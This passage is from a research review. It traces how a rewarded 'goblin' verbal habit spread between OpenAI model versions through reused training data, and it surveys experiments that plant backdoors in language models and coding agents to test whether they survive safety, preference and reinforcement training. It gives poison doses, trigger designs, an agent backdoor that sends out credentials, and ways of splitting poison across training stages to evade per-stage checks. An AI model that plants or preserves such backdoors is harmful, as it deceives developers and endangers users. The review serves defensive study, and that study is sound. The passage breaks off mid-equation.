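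The figures from ChatGPT itself are less even. According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, a news report that borrows OpenAI's title, goblin mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, but fell under Efficient and Professional. These figures reflect everything OpenAI changed between the two releases, so they need not match the training curves. OpenAI does not reconcile the two, and its case for transfer relies mainly on the curves.

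A habit taught under one prompt does not always leak this way. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the goblin habit in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used supervised fine-tuning on answers containing the word "goblin", so their results are about learning from examples, not from reward. When they trained Qwen under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. When they trained under a persona called Playful Mentor, the habit was 61.9 percentage points more common under that persona's prompt than under others, so it mostly stayed with the prompt used in training.

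They propose that a model has a default persona that influences its answers under every prompt, so training under a prompt that evokes a similar persona changes the model everywhere, while training under a more distant persona changes it locally. They measured the distance by comparing the model's internal activations under each prompt with those under no system prompt. Across four behaviors, greater distance correlated with narrower spread, at an average of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

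These results suggest that training under a playful persona should have confined the goblins to that persona fairly well. Earlier training may be one reason it did not. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained the same habit under other prompts. The gap between the training prompt and other prompts shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. Much of that is unsurprising, since the first round had already taught the habit without any persona. But the gap also shrank when the second round taught a different behavior. For sycophancy, which here means confirming a user's wrong answer, it fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. A production model has been through many rounds of training, so a habit rewarded under only one prompt could spread to other prompts more than it would in a model trained for a single round.

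### From rewarded style to training data

The other reason is what happened to the outputs. OpenAI describes a loop that carries a habit out of the stage that taught it:

1. A reward favors playful answers, and some of the favored answers contain a creature word.
2. Reinforcement learning makes such answers more likely, so more of the model's rollouts contain the word.
3. The developer collects rollouts and reuses them as example answers for SFT.
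4. SFT teaches the creature words along with the rest of those answers.
5. The trained model uses the words more readily, and so do its next rollouts.

At the third step, the habit no longer depends on the reward that created it. It is now in a dataset, and any model trained on that data can learn it, even one trained without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI does not say in its account how many examples there were, which model wrote them, or whether they still carried the Nerdy prompt. If they did not, SFT would have taught the style as an ordinary way of answering.

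Copying alone would not make the goblins multiply, however. Suppose a fraction $s$ of the SFT data comes from the previous model's rollouts and the rest contains no goblins. Suppose also that the developer keeps the better-scoring rollouts, and that this makes a goblin answer $k$ times as likely to be kept as any other. If the model mentions goblins at a low rate $q$, and SFT reproduces the rate in its data, the next model's rate is roughly

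$$q' \approx s\,k\,q.$$

The habit grows only if $sk$ is greater than 1. With half the data reused and no selection, a rate of 1% falls to 0.5% in the next model and 0.25% in the one after. If goblin answers are three times as likely to be kept, the rate rises to 1.5% and then to about 2.3%. The formula is a simplification, and OpenAI has published neither $s$ nor $k$. But it implies that a habit grows from one model to the next only if something still favors it, either the choice of rollouts or a fresh round of reinforcement learning.

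Reusing model outputs can also keep a habit from spreading to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues sampled answers from the model before goblin training, with no system prompt, and mixed them into the training data. In Qwen, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.0%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, to 62.7%. Penalizing KL divergence from the original model's answers, again with no system prompt, worked about as well. Whether reused answers spread or contain a habit therefore depends on whether the model that wrote them already had it.

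### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop isn't evidence that the habit was gone from the model's weights, because removing the prompt behind two thirds of the mentions would cut them sharply without any training. OpenAI also removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered out training data containing creature words, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

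GPT-5.5 came out on April 23 (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did even outside Nerdy conversations. Employees testing it in Codex noticed immediately. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, never to talk about such creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query. The instruction suppresses the habit without changing the model itself. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the model to mention goblins again.

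GPT-5.5 could have inherited the habit from earlier weights, learned it from reused rollouts in its SFT data, or picked it up by training on the Nerdy reward before that reward was removed. OpenAI found the words in the SFT data but did not report how much each route contributed.

The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* describes GPT-5.5 as pretrained from scratch, which weakens the case that it inherited the goblin habit from GPT-5.4. If that is right, GPT-5.5 did not start from GPT-5.4's weights, and the habit must have come back through data or reward. OpenAI's goblin post does not mention the new base model, so this remains an inference from a news report. The habit could still have persisted within GPT-5.5's own training, if an early stage taught it and later stages failed to erase it.

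The remedy depends on how the habit passes from one model to the next. If a model inherits it through its weights, filtering the data will not remove it, so the developer has to train against it or go back to an earlier checkpoint. If each model learns it again from reused data, correcting one model will not fix the next, so the developer has to clean the data or change the model that generates it. In either case, the developer also has to remove any faulty reward, because it would keep producing new examples.

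### Measurements that would separate the routes

The easiest test would use checkpoints that OpenAI has already saved. Researchers would count creature words in GPT-5.5's output after pretraining, after SFT and after each stage of reinforcement learning, with and without the Nerdy prompt. A jump after SFT would suggest that the SFT data caused the habit, and a jump during personality training would suggest that the reward did.

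Checkpoints cannot show what would have happened with different data. A stronger test would be to train four versions of a model, all without the Nerdy reward, using each combination of starting weights (from before or after the habit appeared) and SFT data (filtered or unfiltered). A smaller model would be enough.

| Starting weights | SFT data | If the habit persists in weights | If reused data teach it again |
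|---|---|---|---|
| With the habit | Filtered | Present | Absent |
| Without the habit | Unfiltered | Absent | Present |
| With the habit | Unfiltered | Present | Present |
| Without the habit | Filtered | Absent | Absent |

The first two rows show which routes contribute to the habit. If it appears in both rows, both routes contribute, and the two rates show which one matters more. The last row gives the background rate, since people also write about goblins.

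If "goblin" appears in one answer in 1,000, reliably detecting a 64% rise, the increase under ChatGPT's default personality, would take roughly 50,000 answers from each version. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an informal outside test that used far fewer. The post quotes Arena, a site where users compare models, which had plotted creature words across GPT models and said that it used no instruction suppressing them. For the test, short prompts were run ten times each through OpenAI's programming interface. GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins when asked what it would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The post presents this as evidence against an origin in reward training, but OpenAI's account later contradicted that conclusion. Zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate as high as about 26%, and a short question in a neutral tone is unlike the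 playful style that the reward had favored.

OpenAI's published figures stop at GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), newer models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on August 6, but there appears to be no public count of creature words in their output. Later complaints about ChatGPT's language concern other things, such as the swearing described in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately*. The lack of complaints about goblins is weak evidence that the habit has gone, because an instruction in the prompt could also hide it. Even a measured fall would not show whether removing the reward or filtering the data had caused it, since OpenAI did both together.

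### What carries over to a deliberate attacker

The goblin mentions were unplanned, and nobody tried to hide them. They appeared in ordinary conversations, but a well-staffed laboratory still took months after first measuring them to find the cause. A reward tied to a prompt used for 2.5% of responses had also changed answers given without that prompt. An outsider who supplied one flawed training environment among many could have a similar effect, and the developer might mistake the result for a quirk.

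OpenAI's audit worked because the company knew which words to look for, but a developer facing a hidden backdoor usually doesn't. The filter OpenAI applied to its data would also miss a habit with no distinctive vocabulary.

Reusing rollouts as training data is also a poor way to pass on a backdoor. Rollouts contain the behavior only if the trigger occurs in them, so a trigger that never appears in the developer's own tasks produces no examples to copy. To pass the behavior on this way, an attacker would have to make it appear in ordinary rollouts, where people and automated checks might notice it. A backdoor with a rare trigger therefore depends much more on surviving in the weights, and the goblin case offers little evidence about whether it would.

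## Planted triggers under safety and preference training

Researchers can test directly whether a backdoor survives in a model's weights by planting one and then running the training a developer would run next. In tests with safety or preference training, they have nearly always planted the behavior through example answers or documents in the pretraining data, and have used reinforcement learning mainly as the later training that might remove it. Some backdoors survived safety training almost unchanged, others disappeared after one short round, and a few disappeared and then returned without being taught again.

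### The 2024 sleeper-agent result

Most of this work responds to Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), who used SFT to plant backdoors in Claude models. One backdoor made the model repeat a hostile phrase instead of answering whenever the user's message began with a certain tag. Another made it write code with security vulnerabilities. They then tried SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers. They also tried adversarial training, in which they automatically generated prompts that made the model misbehave and penalized the misbehavior. None of these methods removed the backdoors, according to a later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*.

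The reinforcement learning used PPO. Zhan and colleagues report that the code backdoor stayed active throughout, and that in one configuration the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often afterward. Hubinger and colleagues considered two possible explanations, noise and an improvement in the model's general ability. Larger models kept their backdoors better, but according to the replication, Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, so their result doesn't show whether size matters under SFT.

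Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training had the side effect of sharpening backdoored models' recognition of their trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves on 95% of prompts that contain the true trigger and 20% of prompts that contain something similar. Someone searching for bad behavior without knowing the trigger will mostly find prompts of the second kind. Training against those can reduce the 20% to zero and leave the 95% unchanged. The model then passes the developer's tests more often but is just as dangerous when the real trigger appears.

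A planted trigger can also be precise from the start. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. For every poisoned example, they included a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. The model behaved normally on similar-looking triggers, so a search for variants that also worked would have found little to train against.

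### Repeating the experiment in open models

Later researchers could not use Anthropic's models, so they rebuilt the experiment with open ones. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes the closest reconstruction. The replicators used SFT to plant the hostile-phrase backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, until the models produced the phrase on every triggered prompt. In some versions, the ordinary answers in the planting data came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the replicators deleted that reasoning before training. They call this distillation, and Hubinger and colleagues had found that it made backdoors more robust. The replicators also tried two optimizers, the algorithms that turn errors into weight changes. They used Adam, the usual choice, and SOAP.

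The replicators tried to remove the backdoor with SFT on ordinary prompts that did not contain the trigger. In one version, the training answers were normal, helpful ones written by another model, Qwen. In the other, Qwen answered the same sort of prompts in the voice of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the training did not badly damage the model's scores on general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

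| Model | Planting | Output tokens used for planting | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | 181 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | 136 million | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | 127 million | Still there | Mostly gone |
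| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | 37 million | Still there | Still there |

The results in the second-to-last column mostly match those of Hubinger and colleagues, since SFT on normal answers failed to remove four of the five backdoors. But distillation made the backdoors weaker in the replication, the opposite of the 2024 finding. The pirate column suggests that the 2024 result depended on which safety training Hubinger and colleagues chose. The replicators suspect that a model trained to talk in a new way does so on every input, including triggered ones, whereas training on normal answers changes the model little because it already gives such answers.

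Training the model to talk like a pirate did not remove the backdoor, however. The hostile phrase came back when the replicators trained the model to talk normally again, even when the pirate stage had updated all the weights and the return to normal speech had trained only a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights. By the definitions used here, the pirate training suppressed the backdoor and the return to normal speech reactivated it. A developer would face the same problem, because few developers want to release a model that talks like a pirate. The replicators think that training for capability would restore most of the lost scores without bringing the backdoor back, but they did not test this.

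In several runs the backdoor faded early in SFT on normal answers, then returned as the same training continued, without any such change of direction. The replicators saw this in a set of runs that started from different points in the planting of the 70B models. It was not limited to high learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each weight update), and they could not predict or explain it. Golechha and colleagues had seen reward hacking collapse and recover, but in their environments the hack still earned reward. Here the later data contained neither the trigger nor the phrase, so they could not have taught the behavior again. Someone who tested only one checkpoint during such a run could have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

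Some backdoors are easier to remove. The replicators also tested three sleeper agents trained by others, and SFT on normal answers removed the backdoor from all of them with little loss of ability. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a smaller project with the same name as Anthropic's paper, planted the hostile phrase in four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. After one pass through 1,000 examples, 200 of them triggered, the models produced the phrase on at least 95% of triggered prompts. One pass through 1,000 corrective examples then removed the behavior almost completely at every size. *Sleeper Agents* (2026) concludes, with low confidence, that models of 7 billion parameters or fewer are too simple for the backdoor to survive corrective training.

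That conclusion is doubtful because the 8-billion-parameter Llama resisted every attempt to remove the behavior. The quick removal is more likely due to the corrective data, which paired the trigger itself with good answers. The experiment therefore tests what a developer who already knows the trigger can do, and it provides little evidence about ordinary safety training.

### Triggers planted during pretraining

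An attacker who can only post text on the web has to plant a behavior much earlier, during pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models at five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They replaced 0.1% of the data, or about 100 million tokens, with poisoned documents written as conversations. They then applied SFT on helpful conversations and safe answers, followed by DPO on the same datasets. They ran four attacks separately.

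| Attack | Planted behavior | Trigger | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Gibberish instead of an answer | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeating the prompt, which may hold private text | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Belief manipulation | Favoring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Consistent bias on new questions |
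| Jailbreak | Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |

Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect after both stages, compared with an unpoisoned model. Attacks that met this definition varied a good deal in the size of their effects. Denial of service worked almost perfectly, and without the trigger the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones. For belief manipulation, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to two prepared answers, such as praise for one printer brand and praise for another. A shift in those probabilities does not necessarily change what the model writes in a conversation.

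When Zhang and colleagues repeated the denial-of-service attack with less poisoned data, it worked about as well at 0.01% of the data as at 0.1%. At 0.001%, or about a million tokens, it was still clearly present after SFT and DPO. Souly and colleagues planted a similar gibberish backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters with 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, but 100 documents were not enough. They did not put those models through post-training, and they call the earlier evidence inconclusive on whether such backdoors survive it. The smallest amount of poisoned data known to have a lasting effect through SFT and DPO is therefore still Zhang and colleagues' million tokens, in models trained on about 5% of the data in a full pretraining run.

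The jailbreak result seems to contradict Hubinger and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues present it that way, saying that conventional safety training overwrote the backdoor. But it is not clear whether safety training erased the jailbreak or the models had only partly learned it. With the trigger present, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text, unlike the clean ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn a behavior as complicated as answering harmful requests coherently. They could not measure most of the attacks before SFT, because a model that has only been pretrained does not hold conversations, so they give only examples from that stage.

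### Poisoning two stages of post-training

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied attackers who can poison more than one stage of training. They used Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The SFT data had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. To poison this stage, they added a short everyday sentence as a trigger to some of these requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. Poisoning 2% of the refusals (90 examples) made the model comply with more than 90% of triggered harmful requests while still refusing nearly all untriggered ones.

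Either DPO or PPO on unpoisoned human preferences about harmlessness then reduced the attack success rate to near zero in every model, whereas the safety training that Hubinger and colleagues tested had failed to remove the effects of planted triggers.

Sanderson and colleagues next poisoned the preference data too by swapping the preferred and rejected answers on some prompts that contained the trigger. The table shows the attack success rate after SFT and DPO on the smallest Qwen model. The first two columns give the shares of refusal examples and preference pairs that were poisoned.

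| Poison in SFT | Poison in DPO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The paper treats poisoning split across two stages, at 0.5% and 1%, as the same budget as 1.5% in one stage, and concludes that splitting a budget works better than concentrating it. But the percentages refer to different datasets. Half a percent of the refusals is about 22 examples. If the preference set held 40,000 pairs, 1.5% of it would be 600 pairs, while the split attack would use 400 pairs and 22 examples. Counted in examples, the split attack did better with less poison, which strengthens the paper's conclusion. The SFT-only attack, however, was far smaller than its percentage suggests.

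The advantage ends in the last row, where four times as much SFT poison did not make up for halving the DPO poison. SFT poison achieves nothing alone but a good deal when combined with DPO poison, so it is better described as an amplifier than as additive, the term Sanderson and colleagues use. The difference between 92.8% and 100% is also modest, 18 of the 250 test prompts, and a second training run might shift either figure. Their stronger evidence is that the split attack reached a high success rate earlier in DPO training than the concentrated one.

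PPO, where the attacker corrupts the preference pairs that train the reward model, was harder to poison. Either corrupting 5% of the pairs or poisoning 2% of the SFT refusals had almost no effect alone, but doing both made the backdoor appear in the larger models. Qwen 1.7B resisted the combination even with 10% of the pairs corrupted. Sanderson and colleagues call this pattern the single-attacker illusion, because a developer who tests each stage's data for poison separately would conclude that neither stage's poison matters.

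They left out GRPO because it needs no outside preference labels, which an attacker could poison. GRPO is still open to other attacks, and Guo and colleagues planted their jailbreak backdoor through it by supplying tasks.

### Deactivated, or easier to teach again

Sanderson and colleagues conclude from the success of the two-stage attack that clean preference training had only deactivated the SFT backdoor, not eliminated it, which would make their result an example of suppression. But the models in that attack went straight from poisoned SFT to poisoned DPO or PPO, with no clean preference training in between, so their backdoor had not been deactivated when the second round of poisoning began. The results could also mean that the first stage gave the second a better starting point.

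DPO's training objective makes the point concrete, because it measures the model's answers relative to those of the model it started from. Treat the response to a triggered harmful request as a choice between complying and refusing, and let $p$ be the probability of complying before DPO. As a simplification, suppose a given set of preference pairs shifts the log-odds of complying by a fixed amount $\Delta$, whatever the starting point:

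$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \Delta.$$

Invented values for the shifts show what follows.

| Complies with triggered requests after SFT | After clean DPO, $\Delta = -5$ | After poisoned DPO, $\Delta = +3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (clean SFT) | 0.007% | 17% |
| 50% (poisoned SFT) | 0.7% | 95% |

Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning only the SFT data left the attack success rate near zero, poisoning only the DPO data made the attack moderately successful, and poisoning both made it succeed nearly every time. This pattern can be explained without a dormant backdoor that later reactivates. Their results also show why a measured success rate of zero cannot settle whether a backdoor remains. True rates of 0.7% and 0.007% differ a hundredfold, but either would usually produce no more than two or three harmful answers in 250 prompts, and often none.

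Starting from a model with the SFT backdoor matters even more for PPO, because a reward can reinforce only what the model already does sometimes, as He and colleagues found with hint-following. A model with clean SFT refuses nearly every triggered request, so a corrupted reward model has hardly any harmful answers to score highly, whereas a model with the SFT backdoor produces many. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model also helps the attacker, since the backdoored starting model complies with triggered requests.

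One of their experiments puts a clean stage between two poisoned ones. They ran SFT, DPO and PPO in sequence on Llama, poisoning the SFT data and 5% of the reward model's pairs but leaving DPO clean. The backdoor did not return during PPO, though the corrupted reward might have revived it if it had only been dormant after DPO. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen gave the same result. When they poisoned DPO and the reward model instead, the backdoor lasted through PPO. The better-starting-point reading predicts both results, since after clean DPO the model refuses again and PPO has nothing to reinforce. The experiment doesn't show that clean DPO removed the backdoor, because a corrupted reward is a weak attack and some other further training might have revived it.

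Another experiment used different triggers at the two stages, as might happen if two attackers worked independently. Sanderson and colleagues scored the Llama model's answers with an uncorrupted reward model, where lower scores mean more harmful answers. After poisoned SFT and poisoned DPO, the average was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. The SFT trigger's effect was about a ninth of the DPO trigger's. This small effect could be a remnant of the SFT backdoor, or the DPO backdoor could be responding weakly to any sentence added to a harmful request. Testing the SFT trigger on a model with clean SFT and poisoned DPO would distinguish the two explanations. After PPO, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect.

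The deciding experiment would train one model with poisoned SFT, then clean DPO, then poisoned DPO using the original trigger, and a control model with the same stages but clean SFT. If the first model needed fewer poisoned pairs than the control to reach the same success rate, some effect of the poisoned SFT had survived the clean DPO. Sanderson and colleagues' pipelines do not include this sequence. They provide good evidence that clean DPO and PPO drive the backdoor's success rate to near zero, but weak evidence that the backdoor remains in the model.

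### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once, and the amount of planting differs most.

| Experiment | Triggered material planted | Model size (parameters) | Later training | Backdoor afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Large amounts, by SFT | Several Claude sizes | SFT, PPO, adversarial training | Survived |
| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | About 50,000 to 235,000 examples | 8 and 70 billion | SFT on normal answers | Survived in four of five models |
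| *Sleeper Agents* | 200 examples | 0.5 to 7 billion | SFT that included the trigger | Gone |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 100 million tokens, in pretraining | 0.6 to 7 billion | SFT, then DPO | Two of three survived |
| Sanderson and colleagues | About 22 to 180 examples | 1.7 to 8 billion | DPO or PPO | Near zero |

(Zhang and colleagues' belief manipulation, which also survived, had no trigger.)

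**Amount of planting.** The backdoor vanished in experiments with tens or hundreds of planted examples and lasted in most experiments with tens of thousands. The Llama replication isolated this factor by starting removal from checkpoints saved after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of planting and at the end of the run. Longer planting generally gave a more robust backdoor. Zhang and colleagues' results at decreasing doses also suggest this. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning more of the refusals, within a small range of 0.5% to 4%, made no difference to whether the backdoor survived clean DPO.

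The number of poisoned tokens cannot fully explain how well a backdoor survives, because the most durable one in the Llama replication was planted with the fewest, 37 million against more than 120 million for each of the others. The way the poison is arranged seems to matter too. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining an open Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They mixed the poison into the data in three ways, each of which brought the success rate to nearly 100%, then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly in all three cases, but at different speeds. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but had a higher success rate after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues decline to draw a rule from three cases.

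An attack success rate cannot rise above 100%, so it can hide differences that affect whether a behavior survives later training. One model might show the behavior on 99.9% of triggered prompts and another on 99.9999%, and both would get a perfect score on a test with 100 prompts. If later training shifted the log-odds of each by −8, the first would fall to about 25% and the second would stay above 99%. In their work on software agents, Zhan and colleagues avoid this limit by measuring the probability the model assigns to the planted output.

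**Model size.** Hubinger and colleagues found that larger models resisted safety training better, but this has not held up as a general rule. In the Llama replication, the backdoor was harder to remove from an 8-billion-parameter model than from any of the 70-billion-parameter ones, which the replicators call weak evidence that smaller models are more robust. Size made no clear difference in the small Qwen experiment. In Zhang and colleagues' models it clearly mattered only for context extraction, and clean DPO worked equally well on all of Sanderson and colleagues' models. On the separate question of whether an attack works at all, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, ran a range of published attacks under common conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. Earlier work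 had reported that backdoors carry over almost perfectly from one language to another in larger models, but these backdoors failed completely in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters.

The clean data used in later training can overlap with a backdoor by including the trigger with good answers. This was the case in the small Qwen experiment, where the backdoor was removed quickly. However, the experiment had no comparison group trained without the trigger, so we can't tell how much the overlap contributed. The clean data can also include the same kind of request without the trigger. Zhang and colleagues took the harmful requests in their jailbreak documents from the dataset later used for safety training, and the jailbreak did not last. But their context-extraction documents drew on the dataset later used for the helpful conversations, and that backdoor did last, so sharing a source of prompts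 is not enough to erase a backdoor.

The planted behavior itself may explain the difference. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which is the opposite of a jailbreak. It doesn't discourage repeating a prompt or printing gibberish, because the model never does either on ordinary inputs. If so, a backdoor is vulnerable when later training discourages the same behavior on similar inputs. This fits Sanderson and colleagues' results, in which clean preference training erased the jailbreak but the hostile phrase and the insecure code mostly survived. Souly and colleagues' model was trained on a refusal for every poisoned example but still learned the triggered exception, since the poisoned examples kept arriving in the same run. Once they stop, the refusals may spread to triggered requests. Zhang and colleagues came nearest to testing this explanation by giving four attacks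 the same dose and the same post-training, but a jailbreak is also harder to learn than gibberish, which complicates the comparison. The stable but weak backdoor in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* is a possible exception.

None of the experiments above varied only the length of the trigger, so its effect on whether the behavior survives is unknown. Sanderson and colleagues used an ordinary English sentence, and Hubinger and colleagues' hostile-phrase backdoor used a tag that ordinary text would almost never contain. Clean training changes how a model handles everyday sentences much more than how it handles a rare tag, which could make the sentence trigger easier to erase. A longer trigger might be more distinctive and last longer, or it might share more words with the clean data and fade sooner. Li and colleagues observe that triggers now range from single tokens through long templates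 to themes and languages, so length applies to only some of them. A fair test would change only the trigger and keep the planted behavior, the number of examples and the later training the same.

Hubinger and colleagues began with a Claude model trained only to be helpful, while the replicators used Llama models that had already had safety training. The replicators list this difference but did not test its effect. Li and colleagues found that how well a defense works depends jointly on the model's architecture and on whether it was already aligned, so the starting model is a serious candidate for explaining the two projects' different results.

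The Llama replication varied the strength of the later training. With pirate answers, a learning rate of 0.0003 removed the phrase from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, while a rate a third as high took more than ten times as many. Stronger training also does more damage to a model's abilities. The replicators call the loss of ability in their main experiments fairly substantial. On the 8B model, where the phrase was harder to remove, an aggressive setting reduced it only to about 50% while mathematics scores fell by more than 20%. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from how much damage each group of researchers would accept before calling a backdoor permanent.

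## Backdoored agents under further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

An agent acts through tools, so a backdoor in one can leak a password or delete files while the text shown to the user looks normal. Developers often build agents by taking another company's weights, training them with supervised fine-tuning on records of successful tool use, and then running reinforcement learning on tasks. Three research groups have planted a backdoor before some or all of these stages and then run those stages on clean data. All three planted it with supervised training or pretraining documents rather than reward, so their results bear on whether reinforcement learning removes a backdoor, but only indirectly on how long a behavior taught by reward would last.

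### Software agents through SFT and then GRPO

Zhan and colleagues used SFT to plant a backdoor in three open Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters (3B, 7B and 30B), which served as agents that fix bugs in software repositories. When an agent read code containing a certain comment, the trigger, the backdoor made it send a file of credentials to an outside server. The training data consisted of about 2,300 pairs of trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent at work. One trajectory in each pair contained the trigger and the malicious command, and the other had the same context without the trigger and a normal next step.

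The researchers then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer would, with 3,000 SFT updates on 5,000 clean trajectories of solved tasks, followed by 150 steps of GRPO on a pool of 1,600 other tasks. The GRPO reward gave full credit for fixing the bug, partial credit for a patch that resembled the correct one, and nothing if the agent produced no patch. The sets of tasks used for planting the backdoor, for the developer's SFT and for testing did not overlap. The attacker in this scenario knows what kind of work the agent will do and which agent software it will run in, but has never seen the developer's data.

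To measure attack success, Zhan and colleagues gave the model 100 unfinished trajectories containing the trigger and had it write the next step once for each. They counted a success only if that step was a valid command sending the right file to the right address. They measured ordinary ability on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues.

| Model | Attack success as released | After SFT | After RL | Issues solved before planting | As released | After SFT | After RL |
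|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 2.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 4.3% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 33.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |

SFT caused nearly all of the drop in the backdoor's success rate, though the rate fluctuated during SFT. Reinforcement learning then changed the rate by no more than one point in any of the three models. On the same 100 trajectories without the trigger, no model sent the file in any of the checks during reinforcement learning.

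An attacker who prepares the model before releasing it can considerably raise the backdoor's survival, from 20% to 76% after both stages on the 7B model. The prepared models are also a better test of the reinforcement learning stage, because more of the backdoor remained when that stage began. Reinforcement learning barely changed survival, which went from 74% to 76% on the 7B model, from 37% to 36% on the 30B model and from 21% to 22% on the 3B model.

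Zhan and colleagues ran a second test in which the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the trajectory, when the agent had little history. The 30B model's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, while the 7B model's stayed at 2%. They say that neither the mechanism behind such increases nor their reproducibility is settled. Chance could explain the 30B model's increase, since 6 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, and 12 with a rate of about 6% to 20%. In an earlier version of the experiment, the 7B model's rate rose more, from 51% to 70%. That increase is too large to attribute to chance in a sample of 100, but it comes from a single training run on overlapping data sets, which Zhan and colleagues later replaced with separate ones.

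### Strength and gradient compatibility

Since SFT was the stage that eroded the backdoor, Zhan and colleagues looked for properties of the released model that would predict how much of it survives SFT. They start from the backdoor loss, which measures how unlikely the model finds the planted behavior when the trigger is present:

$$\mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x_\delta)\big].$$

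Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x_\delta)$ is the probability that the model shows the planted behavior on a triggered input. A loss near zero means the model is almost certain to misbehave.

One step of clean SFT changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\, G_{cl}$. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $G_{cl}$ is the gradient of the loss on clean data, meaning the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Let $G_{bd}$ be the gradient of the backdoor loss. For a small step, a first-order expansion gives

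$$\mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{bd}^{\top} G_{cl}.$$

$G_{bd}^{\top} G_{cl}$ is the dot product of the backdoor and clean-data gradients. If it is positive, a step that improves the model on clean data also lowers the backdoor loss and so strengthens the backdoor, while a negative product means the step weakens it.

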